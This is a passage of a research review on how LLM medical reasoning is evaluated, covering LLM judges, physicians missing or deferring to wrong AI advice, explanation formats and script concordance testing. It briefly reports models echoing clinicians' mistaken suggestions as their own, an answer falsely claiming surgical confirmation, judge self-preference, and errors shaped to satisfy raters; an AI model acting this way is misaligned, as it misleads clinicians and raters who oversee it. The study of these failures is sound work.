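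The scores for depth of justification are more troubling. This dimension covers the causal explanation that links the evidence to the diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini never scored below 0.50 on it, even when raters knew the diagnosis was wrong, while HuatuoGPT often scored 0.25. GPT-4o-mini's scores may be fair, since a wrong diagnosis can be a sensible reading of a case that is missing its best clue. But a respectable score for justification doesn't establish that the diagnosis is right.

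Diagnostic precision correlated with depth of justification at 0.692 and with communication at 0.482, so wrong answers tended to get lower marks for their explanations and writing too. Some of this could be a halo effect, because a rater who has just given a diagnosis 0 may mark the supporting paragraph more harshly. For the same reason, neither correlation shows how well a rater could identify wrong answers from the prose alone.

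One case involved a five-day-old boy who weighed 1,700 grams. He had been vomiting without bile since birth and had passed no stool. His first X-ray showed a single bubble of gas, in the stomach, and a later one showed two. He had pyloric atresia, a complete blockage at the stomach's outlet. At Level 0, both models diagnosed duodenal atresia, a blockage slightly further along.

GPT-4o-mini's answer listed the key findings and gave reasons for or against each of five possible diagnoses. Pyloric atresia was not among the five. The answer correctly described the double bubble as a typical sign of duodenal atresia. It also included the false claim that the findings at surgery confirmed duodenal atresia, an error that a reader could detect only with the case record.

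HuatuoGPT mentioned pyloric atresia as plausible before choosing duodenal atresia. The researchers call this a reasoning-to-output mismatch, and they used a program to search for it in every wrong answer. The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in the reasoning for 59 of GPT-4o-mini's 86 wrong answers (68.6%) and 44 of HuatuoGPT's 100.

The prompt demanded three to five candidates, and a model that lists five diseases will often include the right one without favouring it. The 68.6% is therefore not the share of cases in which GPT-4o-mini identified the right diagnosis but failed to give it as its final answer. The mismatch still matters for grading, because graders who credit a good list of possibilities would disagree about many of these 59 answers with graders who count only the final diagnosis.

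### LLM judges that had the answer

Human raters gave HuatuoGPT's diagnosis of the newborn 0, but automated judges gave it full marks even though they had been given the correct diagnosis. To see how common such approvals were, the researchers collected 142 outputs that the human raters had scored at 0.25 or below. Four LLM judges then scored them, with access to the case, rubric, complete output and correct diagnosis. A score of 0.75 or more counted as approval.

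| Judge | Known failures approved |
|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 of 138 (100%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 126 of 142 (88.7%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 80 of 141 (56.7%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 (47.9%) |

An output counted as one of the 142 failures if it scored low on any dimension, including communication, so not all of the failures were wrong diagnoses. GPT-4o-mini approved 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses, and Llama approved 81.0%. GPT-4o-mini also approved 97.0% of the outputs that humans had failed for differential reasoning, which helped raise its overall rate.

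*CLExEval* attributes that 97.0% to judges being swayed by fluent reasoning. Another possible explanation is that a judge that already has the right diagnosis overlooks the lack of alternatives, even though the rubric gives its lowest mark for differential reasoning to an answer that names one disease and weighs no others. The evidence of self-preference is also ambiguous. HuatuoGPT scored its own outputs 0.096 higher than the other judges did, but a judge that rates everything highly would show a similar gap on any model's outputs.

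Stronger AI judges do better, though unevenly. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared frontier models with physicians on five tasks, including the Landmark and Grey Matters cases. On a set of teaching cases, Claude agreed with physicians' scores more often than physicians agreed with each other (82% against 77%), and the same was true for emergency patients (91% against 88%). On the Landmark cases, Gemini reached 68% agreement, while Claude and GPT-5 reached 28–30%. No model matched the physicians on all five tasks. The researchers tested four of the tasks for self-preference and found no systematic sign of it.

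LLM judges seem to agree more with physicians when the task is narrow and has explicit categories. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians (kappa 0.852) for a judge that sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into the same four categories the physicians used. For complex reasoning, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.71 for agreement between models and physicians. Agreement among physicians ranged from 0.569 to 0.730, which limits how closely a model can agree with them.

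Judges may also need more than the correct answer. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, collected explanations from 12 models for 500 hard medical questions. Medical experts scored each explanation by the share of necessary reasoning steps it contained. When GPT-4o-mini scored the explanations using only the question and the correct answer, its scores correlated weakly with the experts', at between 0.01 and 0.27 depending on which model had written the explanations. When it had the experts' own step-by-step solutions, the correlations rose to between 0.68 and 0.87. Some of that gain was inevitable, because the judge was now looking for the steps that experts had chosen.

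### Looking for faults without the answer

Physicians can learn something from the reasoning even without being told the correct answer. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 questions from the US medical licensing examination with the multiple-choice options removed. Two attending physicians then read 100 of its explanations, without seeing the question, the official answer or the grade, and noted every false or illogical statement.

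They found faults in 65% of the explanations for wrong answers and in 18% of those for right answers. GPT-4 got 78% of the full set of questions right with this prompt. If that rate also held for the 100 explanations, the numbers would look roughly like this:

| | Fault found | No fault found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Right answer | 14 | 64 | 78 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

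Before reading an explanation, a physician would put the chance that its answer is wrong at 22%. That chance would rise to 50% if the explanation had a fault and fall to 11% if it didn't. Reading for faults is therefore informative, but half of the faulty explanations would support correct answers, and about a third of the wrong answers would have explanations without a fault.

Savage and colleagues also report an average of 0.11 faults per right answer, but if 18% of those explanations had at least one fault, the average must be at least 0.18. They don't report how closely the two physicians agreed about faults. Both physicians had helped to grade GPT-4's answers, so they may have recognised some of the explanations.

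With the question hidden, the physicians could check medical facts and whether the conclusion followed from the findings GPT-4 mentioned, but they couldn't tell if it had left a finding out. Such omissions may explain some of the wrong answers in which they found no fault.

The same study shows that a prompt can change GPT-4's style of reasoning with little effect on its accuracy. Savage and colleagues prompted the model to reason in four ways that doctors learn: by building a differential diagnosis, by matching patterns of symptoms, by working through the physiology, and by updating probabilities. It produced convincing examples of all four. Its accuracy ranged from 72% to 78%, compared with 76% for an ordinary step-by-step prompt, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A physician who trusts an explanation more because it works through the physiology would be responding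 to a style set by the prompt.

Zhou and colleagues' experts had the answers, but the scores they gave explanations correlated only moderately with whether the model's answer was right, averaging 0.436 across the 12 models. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, got the highest reasoning score (0.759) but answered 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 scored lower for reasoning but answered 69.2% correctly.

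This pattern could come from how Zhou and colleagues score reasoning, although they take it as a sign that accuracy is a poor guide to medical reasoning. Their method counts the necessary steps that are present and subtracts nothing for false ones. If a question needs five steps, an explanation that gets four right and then draws the wrong conclusion scores 0.8, while a terse one that states two steps and the right answer scores 0.4. The reasoning scores therefore favour models that write everything down, much as R-IDEA does.

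### Surgeons before and after seeing the answer

In *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery*, Leon, Feng and colleagues (2026) had the same experts rate the same answers, first without a reference answer and then with one. Three senior heart surgeons wrote 15 scenarios and a suggested answer to each. Five other surgeons judged the responses of five models, including o1 and GPT-4, against ten yes-or-no criteria, such as patient safety and the absence of invented claims. They then read the suggested answers and could revise their ratings.

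The surgeons later changed about a tenth of their ratings. Of all ratings, 7.57% went from yes to no and 2.59% from no to yes, so by their own later judgement they had first been too generous more often than too harsh. On the five criteria with the most weight, which included safety, 10.16% went from yes to no and 3.68% from no to yes.

A scenario about choosing a ring size for a mitral valve repair had the most downgrades, at 27.2% of ratings. Four of the five models recommended 30–32 mm and derived it step by step from the ultrasound measurements, but the suggested answer was 36–38 mm. In another scenario, a patient was deteriorating after a Fontan operation, which leaves blood to flow to the lungs without a heart chamber to pump it. The patient needed fluid, but GPT-4 recommended a diuretic, which removes fluid, in an otherwise largely correct analysis.

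Leon and colleagues blame fluent, well-structured prose for the initial approvals. Their study can't test this because it didn't vary the prose. A surgeon who misjudged the ring size might have approved a clumsy answer just as readily. The number of revisions is also an inexact count of mistakes. Some surgeons may have deferred to their colleagues' suggested answer, and others may have left a bad rating alone because changing it was optional.

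The five surgeons agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.083 before they saw the suggested answers and 0.130 afterwards. If they had disagreed mainly because they didn't know the answers, seeing the answers should have made them agree much more. They probably differed over something the answers did not settle, such as how serious a flaw must be for a response to count as unsafe.

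### How skewed ratings distort agreement

The six rheumatologists in *Harnessing ChatGPT and GPT-4 for evaluating the rheumatology questions* scored the reasoning of both GPT-4 and ChatGPT, a weaker model, on the same 143 questions and five-point scale. ChatGPT's scores were more spread out than GPT-4's, which were bunched near the top.

| | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 93.7% | 66.4% |
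| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.225 | 0.624 |
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.924 | 0.759 |

The six raters agreed far more about ChatGPT when agreement was measured by alpha, but more about GPT-4 when it was measured by AC2. The two statistics differ in how much agreement they attribute to chance. An invented example with two raters and simple verdicts shows the effect. In both sets below, the raters agree on 90 of 100 explanations, and their ten disagreements split evenly.

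| | Mixed set | Mostly sound set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say sound | 45 | 88 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Both say unsound | 45 | 2 |
| Chance agreement, kappa | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Chance agreement, AC1 | 50% | 13% |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the mostly sound set, each rater calls 93 of the 100 explanations "sound". Two people who did that at random would agree on 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 87% of the explanations. The raters agreed on 90%, which is 3 points above chance out of a possible 13, so kappa is 0.03/0.13 = 0.23. Alpha corrects for chance in much the same way.

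AC1, the yes-or-no form of AC2, is based on the assumption that raters who nearly always give the same verdict are rarely guessing. Chance agreement is therefore 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 13%, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13)/0.87 = 0.89. AC2 extends the method to rating scales and gives partial credit for ratings that are close, such as a 4 and a 5.

The high AC2 for GPT-4 means that another rheumatologist from the same pool would probably also have given its reasoning a 4 or a 5. It doesn't prove that the raters read carefully, since raters who gave every explanation full marks without looking at it would have an AC2 of 1. The low alpha means that the scores are of little use for finding GPT-4's weaker explanations.

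The scale itself probably raised alpha for ChatGPT. The scale's instructions limited wrong answers to at most 3 points and gave right answers at least 3, regardless of the reasoning. ChatGPT got a third of the questions wrong, and any rater with the official answers would have marked those down. Some of the raters' agreement about ChatGPT's reasoning therefore came from using the same official answers.

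Skew also affects comparisons between larger studies. In HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, physicians decide whether a model's response meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, and 77% of their verdicts were "met", which gives a calculated kappa of roughly 0.36. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians agreed slightly less often, on 75.6% of items, but their kappa was higher, at 0.512. Those two figures imply chance agreement of only about 50%, which explains the higher kappa.

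High agreement values need the same scrutiny. Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, report a perfect kappa of 1.000 between two kidney specialists, but both specialists could see the correct labels. Yeh and colleagues therefore describe it as agreement in applying a rubric. Savage and colleagues' graders reached 0.98 when they checked GPT-4's exam diagnoses against the official ones, but this is outcome grading, which leaves little room for disagreement.

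The ICC of 0.802 in *CLExEval* comes from harder judgements, but the study's design made a high value more likely. The raters had practised with the rubric. The answers also varied widely in quality, because the researchers had removed clues in stages and used two unequal models, and such variation by itself raises an ICC.

Whether raters are harsh or lenient matters little in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to differences between physicians, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving raters more complete cases should therefore reduce disagreement more than selecting raters more strictly, although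 missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

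## Whether an explanation helps its reader catch a wrong answer

The raters in *CLExEval* almost certainly knew each correct diagnosis, so their scores could not show whether a good explanation would have led them to accept a wrong diagnosis. Other researchers have tested this more directly by giving people answers that are sometimes wrong, often with reasons, and recording how they respond. In most of these experiments, people use the answers as advice rather than rate them.

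### Clinicians given wrong advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed nine cases of acute respiratory failure to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Two cases had no AI input and served as a baseline, Physician's Weekly (2023) reported. Six came with predictions from AI models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

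Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above baseline when they saw ordinary AI predictions with explanations. It fell 11.3 points below baseline when they saw biased predictions, and adding explanations did not prevent the loss. However, the explanations were images rather than written reasons. They could show which parts of the input the model relied on, but they gave doctors no chain of inferences to check.

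Other experiments with explanations of this older kind also found little benefit. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding maps of the image areas behind each prediction did not significantly improve their accuracy further (88.5%). *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) found that people could tell to some extent when an AI was wrong, but explanations did not significantly change this ability.

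Written advice can mislead even doctors trained to question it. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan with 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

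| | Error-free advice | Advice with errors | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These figures seem to cover all six patients. If the two groups did equally well on the three patients with sound recommendations, the physicians given flawed advice scored only about 62% on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so this estimate would understate the effect on those who read the errors.

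The gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice, because the control group had correct advice. Jabbour and colleagues could separate the two because they had a baseline without AI. The question in NEJM Clinician is how vulnerable physicians are to a "fluency trap", but Qazi and colleagues did not vary the prose or give anyone a diagnosis without reasons, so their trial shows that wrong advice misled physicians but not that the reasons attached to it did.

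### Reasons compared with a bare answer

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the explanation. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The researchers kept the model's own mistakes and added none.

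| What radiologists saw | Model's first diagnosis correct | Followed when correct | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each briefly justified | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those given only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. It may have helped compared with a ranked list, but there is no sign that it helped compared with a diagnosis alone, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with and without the steps.

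The advantage of the steps over a bare diagnosis seems to have arisen because the model was right slightly more often when it reasoned in steps, and because radiologists were more willing to follow it when it was right. An advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the model was correct. But among cases the model got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with the steps, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, and the steps no longer had a significant effect.

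R-IDEA rewards ranked lists, but the radiologists behaved most uncritically when they were given them. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of diseases that are not on it. Length is probably not the cause, because the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step answers 189. However, the model made seven mistakes when it gave lists and four when it gave steps, and some of the seven may have been harder to spot. The radiologists found all three kinds of output about equally helpful, so asking them which one they valued would not have revealed the difference in their behaviour.

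*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of skin diagnosis, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The AI tool gave its prediction and confidence, either alone or with similar images, heat maps or a plain-language explanation from a language model. The written explanations had the largest effects on lay people, both helpful and harmful. Their accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

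Average accuracy can hide harm like that seen in lay people when the AI is wrong. If the 13-point gain with right answers and the 21-point loss with wrong ones are both percentage points from the same starting level, explanations raise average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 62% of the time, because 0.62 × 13 roughly equals 0.38 × 21. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the average gain is nearly 10 points, even though each wrong answer misleads more people. A study has to report results separately for right and wrong answers to show whether explanations help readers catch mistakes.

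### Deference and failure to detect

Doctors can accept a model's wrong diagnosis because they check its reasoning and miss the error, or because they defer to the model, trusting it enough to skip the check or set aside their own doubts. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) draw on a philosophical account in which an authority's verdict replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. They argue that visible reasoning makes deference possible by making a model appear to think, and that people then defer if they also believe the model knows more than they do. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiment.

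An invented example shows why the distinction matters for ratings. At each of two hospitals, 100 doctors receive the same wrong advice with an explanation, and 40 follow it. Researchers then ask those 40 to mark any false statement in the explanation. At the first hospital 30 of them find the error, and at the second only 5 do. Both groups were equally unsafe as users of the advice, but most of the first group would make competent raters, because they had mainly deferred to the advice and could find the error when asked to look. The second group would need more knowledge or a reference answer.

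None of the clinical trials above included that second step. Spitzer and colleagues counted a radiologist as following the model whenever the two diagnoses matched, even if the radiologist would have made the same mistake alone. Still, some results point to deference to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The suggestions were categories on a standard scale rather than written arguments, so persuasive prose cannot explain the drop.

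Columbia DBMI reports that clinicians in the skin study deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, and that among physicians the effect was particularly strong with written explanations. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference, because changing the order does not change what a doctor knows about skin disease. Deciding first protects doctors less if they then tell the model their decision, because models often repeat a clinician's mistaken suggestions as if they had reached them independently, as Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*.

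Experts can also trust AI too little. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes evidence of "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies on the subject found it, and it was strongest among highly trained experts. A doctor who rejected everything an AI proposed would catch every planted error but also reject every correct answer. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so overriding it lowered their accuracy on average.

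### Six ways of presenting a solution

Deference matters less when the task is to find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave that task to 50 people recruited through university classes, who were not experts in evaluating reasoning. The problems were school arithmetic, factual questions that combine several pieces of information, and logic puzzles. GPT-5 wrote a solution to each one in six formats, and the researchers kept only the problems it got right in all six. They then planted one error in some of the solutions.

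Each participant looked for errors in all six versions of one problem, only some of which were flawed. Participants also answered questions about structure and trust, and at the end of the session they chose the format they had found most helpful overall.

| Format | Chosen as most helpful | Flawed solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged | Right step, if a step was named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
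| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 11 | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 |
| Several attempts and a majority answer | 0 | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 |
| A plan, then the solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 |
| A series of smaller questions | 11 | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 |
| A general template applied to the problem | 7 | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 |

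Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but that plain steps are better for checking. The preference is clear only if the three structured formats are counted together, which gives them 31 votes. The most popular structured format beat plain steps by two votes, and five participants saw no difference between the formats.

Participants flagged at least 92% of the flawed solutions in every format, so the errors were noticeable in all of them. That figure slightly overstates how many errors they caught, because it includes people who answered that they could not determine whether there was an error. Plain steps produced the fewest false alarms, but the difference between 2 of 26 and 5 of 24 could easily be due to chance.

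The formats differed most in how well participants could locate the error. With plain steps, 21 of the 22 who named a step chose the right one, compared with 12 of 21 when the solution began with a plan. This may be because a mistaken assumption can appear in both the plan and the working, leaving two places to point to. Participants did nearly as well with a series of smaller questions as with plain steps, so structure itself does not seem to be the obstacle. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers planted errors in only two of the formats for the factual questions.

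Participants' opinions roughly matched their performance. When asked which format made incorrect steps easiest to detect, they chose plain steps most often, with 16 votes. For finding where the reasoning went wrong, they most often chose the smaller questions, followed by plain steps, and they had located errors best in those two formats.

On a separate set of solutions, participants rated whether they would check the reasoning before using it, from 1 (definitely) to 5 (no). Direct answers averaged 1.84 and the other formats between 2.30 and 2.64, so people felt less need to check an answer when they could see more of its reasoning. The researchers had planted no errors in those solutions, so the extra trust was not misplaced, and participants reported only what they intended to do. But readers lose part of the benefit of seeing the steps if the steps also make them less likely to check a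 wrong answer.

### What drives a preference

*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) found that correctness was one of the strongest predictors of which explanation readers chose, which suggests that they don't choose purely for style. The study used existing records in which people had compared two models' answers. These covered 1,367 mathematics and logic questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote between answers, and 80 questions from MT-Bench, a smaller test collection.

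Three language models scored each explanation on 12 attributes, including correctness, completeness, conciseness and grammar, and the three lead authors also scored a sample. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict people's choices from these scores, and used a method called SHAP to measure how much each attribute contributed to each prediction. Two collections and four sources of scores gave eight rankings of the attributes. Correctness was in the top five in all eight rankings, completeness in seven and grammar in none.

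This is evidence that style alone doesn't explain preferences, but it has limits. Plausibility, or how convincing an explanation sounds, was in the top five in five rankings and came first in two. Also, a language model or an author judged correctness without comparing the answers to an answer key. If polished prose led both the voters and the scorers to believe a false step, a choice caused by style would be counted as a preference for correctness. Grammar may have ranked low because nearly all the answers were grammatical and so differed little in that respect.

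The voters were also members of the public, and many may have been unable to check a difficult proof. They favoured answers judged correct, which suggests that people try to choose the right answer. This does not show how often they succeed when the wrong answer is well argued.

### From taking advice to rating it

The physicians in these trials needed a diagnosis and could use the model's or find their own, while a rater has to judge the model's answer, often with instructions to look for specific faults. To the extent that physicians followed wrong advice out of deference, the share who did so probably overstates how many would approve the same advice as raters. But instructions do not make up for missing knowledge. The heart surgeons in Leon and colleagues' study rated answers against explicit criteria and still withdrew some approvals after reading the suggested answers.

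Time may matter less in this comparison than it appears. Qazi and colleagues' physicians had more than 12 minutes per patient, and Spitzer and colleagues set no upper limit on time. Both groups probably worked under less pressure than doctors on a ward, but wrong advice still affected their diagnoses. Neither experiment varied the time available, so neither shows how much slower reading would help.

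A reference answer would have exposed the wrong diagnoses in all of the clinical trials, but it helps much less in finding a false step in reasoning that reaches a correct answer. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists agreed with GPT-4's diagnosis 94% of the time when the diagnosis was right but the step-by-step reasoning was faulty. They were right to agree, but nobody recorded whether they had noticed the faults.

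Raters may also encounter errors less often than trial participants do. Half of the recommendations in one arm of Qazi and colleagues' trial were flawed, whereas a rater of a strong model may read dozens of sound answers between mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues used a run of ten correct suggestions to make their system credible, and a long run of good answers could make a rater less watchful in the same way. Planted errors may also be easier to find than those of a model rewarded in training for satisfying raters.

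Evaluators can remove some causes of deference. Hiding whether a person or a model wrote an answer makes it harder for raters to defer to a machine or to mark its answer down out of distrust. Asking raters to write their own answer before they read the model's should also help, given what happened in the skin study when clinicians saw the AI's suggestion first.

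## Scoring doctors and models by agreement with an expert panel

Evaluators can also keep prose from influencing a score by not asking for written answers. Medical schools have done this for decades with script concordance testing (SCT), named after "scripts", the mental pictures of typical illnesses that doctors build up through experience. A test-taker reads a short case with a possible diagnosis, learns one new fact, and rates how much it changes the likelihood of that diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). Some questions are about a test or treatment instead of a diagnosis.

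The answer key comes from a panel of experts who answer the same questions. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, describe the score as the degree to which a test-taker's judgements match the panel's. In the usual method, the credit for a response depends on how popular it was with the panel:

credit = panel members who chose the response / panel members who chose the most popular response

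The man with chest pain in the first section could supply a question, with aortic dissection as the suspected diagnosis and the normal chest X-ray as the new fact. Suppose that, of ten emergency physicians, six answer −1, three answer 0 and one answers −2:

| Response | Panel members | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| −1 | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 | 0 | 0 |

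According to the model's note, the normal X-ray excluded dissection. The nearest response on the scale is −2, which scores 0.17, but the same claim would score at least one point on R-IDEA.

A test-taker who chooses −1 for a bad reason, or by guessing, can still get full credit, because SCT grades only the outcome of a single inference. Examiners don't see the reasons, so they also have little to tell a student who answers badly. *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* lists the difficulty of giving clear feedback as one of the method's limitations.

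### Ten models on 750 questions

McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, assembled 750 SCT questions from ten medical datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. They compared language models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. This first version covered four models, and the one published in the journal NEJM AI covered ten. PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the published version, gives five of the scores:

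| Model | Trained to reason before answering | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | No | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Yes | 52.1% |

Models matched or beat the students on several of the examinations, but none reached the level of senior residents or attending physicians. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are useful here mainly for comparison with other measures of the same models. In the experiments by Brodeur and colleagues, o1-preview far outscored attending physicians on R-IDEA. On SCT questions, however, it scored lower than both attending physicians and GPT-4o.

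According to PcMed Project, the reasoning models chose strong, definitive answers too often. Pittman, in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*, quotes the paper as saying they "Underused the 0 response". McCoy told the student newspaper The Gateway, in *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, that about 30% of the questions contained a red herring, a new fact that should not change the diagnosis. Clinicians ignored these facts, but the models treated them as significant about 90% of the time. McCoy also worried that models "will explain a mistake in a way that makes you agree with them", which SCT can't test because nobody reads an explanation.

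PcMed Project suggests that training models to explain their thinking step by step may make them less flexible under uncertainty. The scores give this mixed support, since the best model was trained to reason, but so were the three that scored below GPT-4o.

### Credit for staying near the middle

Long before anyone gave these tests to language models, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) warned in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* that the scoring penalises people who use the ends of the scale. Test designers look for questions on which experts differ somewhat, and the experts' answers to such questions rarely cluster at −2 or +2. Extreme responses therefore earn less credit on average than responses near the middle.

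A hypothetical three-question test shows how large the effect can be. One test-taker answers 0 every time without reading the questions. Another always judges correctly whether a fact is relevant and which way it points, but overstates its strength.

| New fact | Panel of ten | Always answers 0 | Right direction, too strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the diagnosis | Six +1, three 0, one +2 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
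| Counts against it | Six −1, three 0, one −2 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Is irrelevant | Six 0, three +1, one −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 67% | 44% |

Lineberry and colleagues found the same thing when they reanalysed real scores from an earlier test. Examinees could have raised their scores greatly by never choosing an extreme response. Someone who chose the midpoint for every question would have outscored most of the examinees who used the scale as intended.

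This makes the models' scores hard to interpret. If 0 was the panel's most common answer on the 30% of questions with red herrings, and earned an average credit of 0.4 on the others, a program that always answered 0 would have scored 58%, about the same as o1-preview. A model that tended to give extreme answers would have lost points even where it interpreted the case correctly.

But overstatement can be a real fault. A doctor who reads a normal X-ray as near-proof that there is no dissection may give the anticoagulant to a patient who has one. The red-herring result is also harder to blame on the credit formula, because it measures how often models gave any weight to an irrelevant fact, though the experts still decide which facts are irrelevant.

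A radiology test offers some evidence about overconfidence without relying on a panel's view of how confident an answer should be. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test of 16 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, on 200 cases. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". Confident correct answers earned the most points, and the scoring penalized overconfidence. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model scored 758. Because the score combines accuracy with confidence, some of the radiologists' lead may come from getting more diagnoses right.

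### Contradictory answers and changing panels

Lineberry and colleagues also object that the scoring key can reward contradictory answers. Suppose five panel members say that a fact makes a diagnosis more likely (+1), four say less likely (−1), and one says it makes no difference (0). An answer of +1 then scores 1, −1 scores 0.8, and 0 scores 0.2. The key gives high credit to two answers that can't both be right, and little to the one between them.

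Their remaining complaint is about the choice of panel. Studies of SCT had mostly reported coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently people score across a test's questions, and had generally ignored the error that comes from using one panel instead of another, or from asking the same people on a different day. That error can be large for a single question. If half of all emergency physicians would answer −1 to the X-ray question, 40% would answer 0 and 10% would answer −2, then about three in ten randomly chosen panels of ten would make 0 the most popular answer. Over hundreds of questions, these chance errors largely cancel out in a total score, but a mistaken belief that most physicians share does not, because nearly every panel will contain it.

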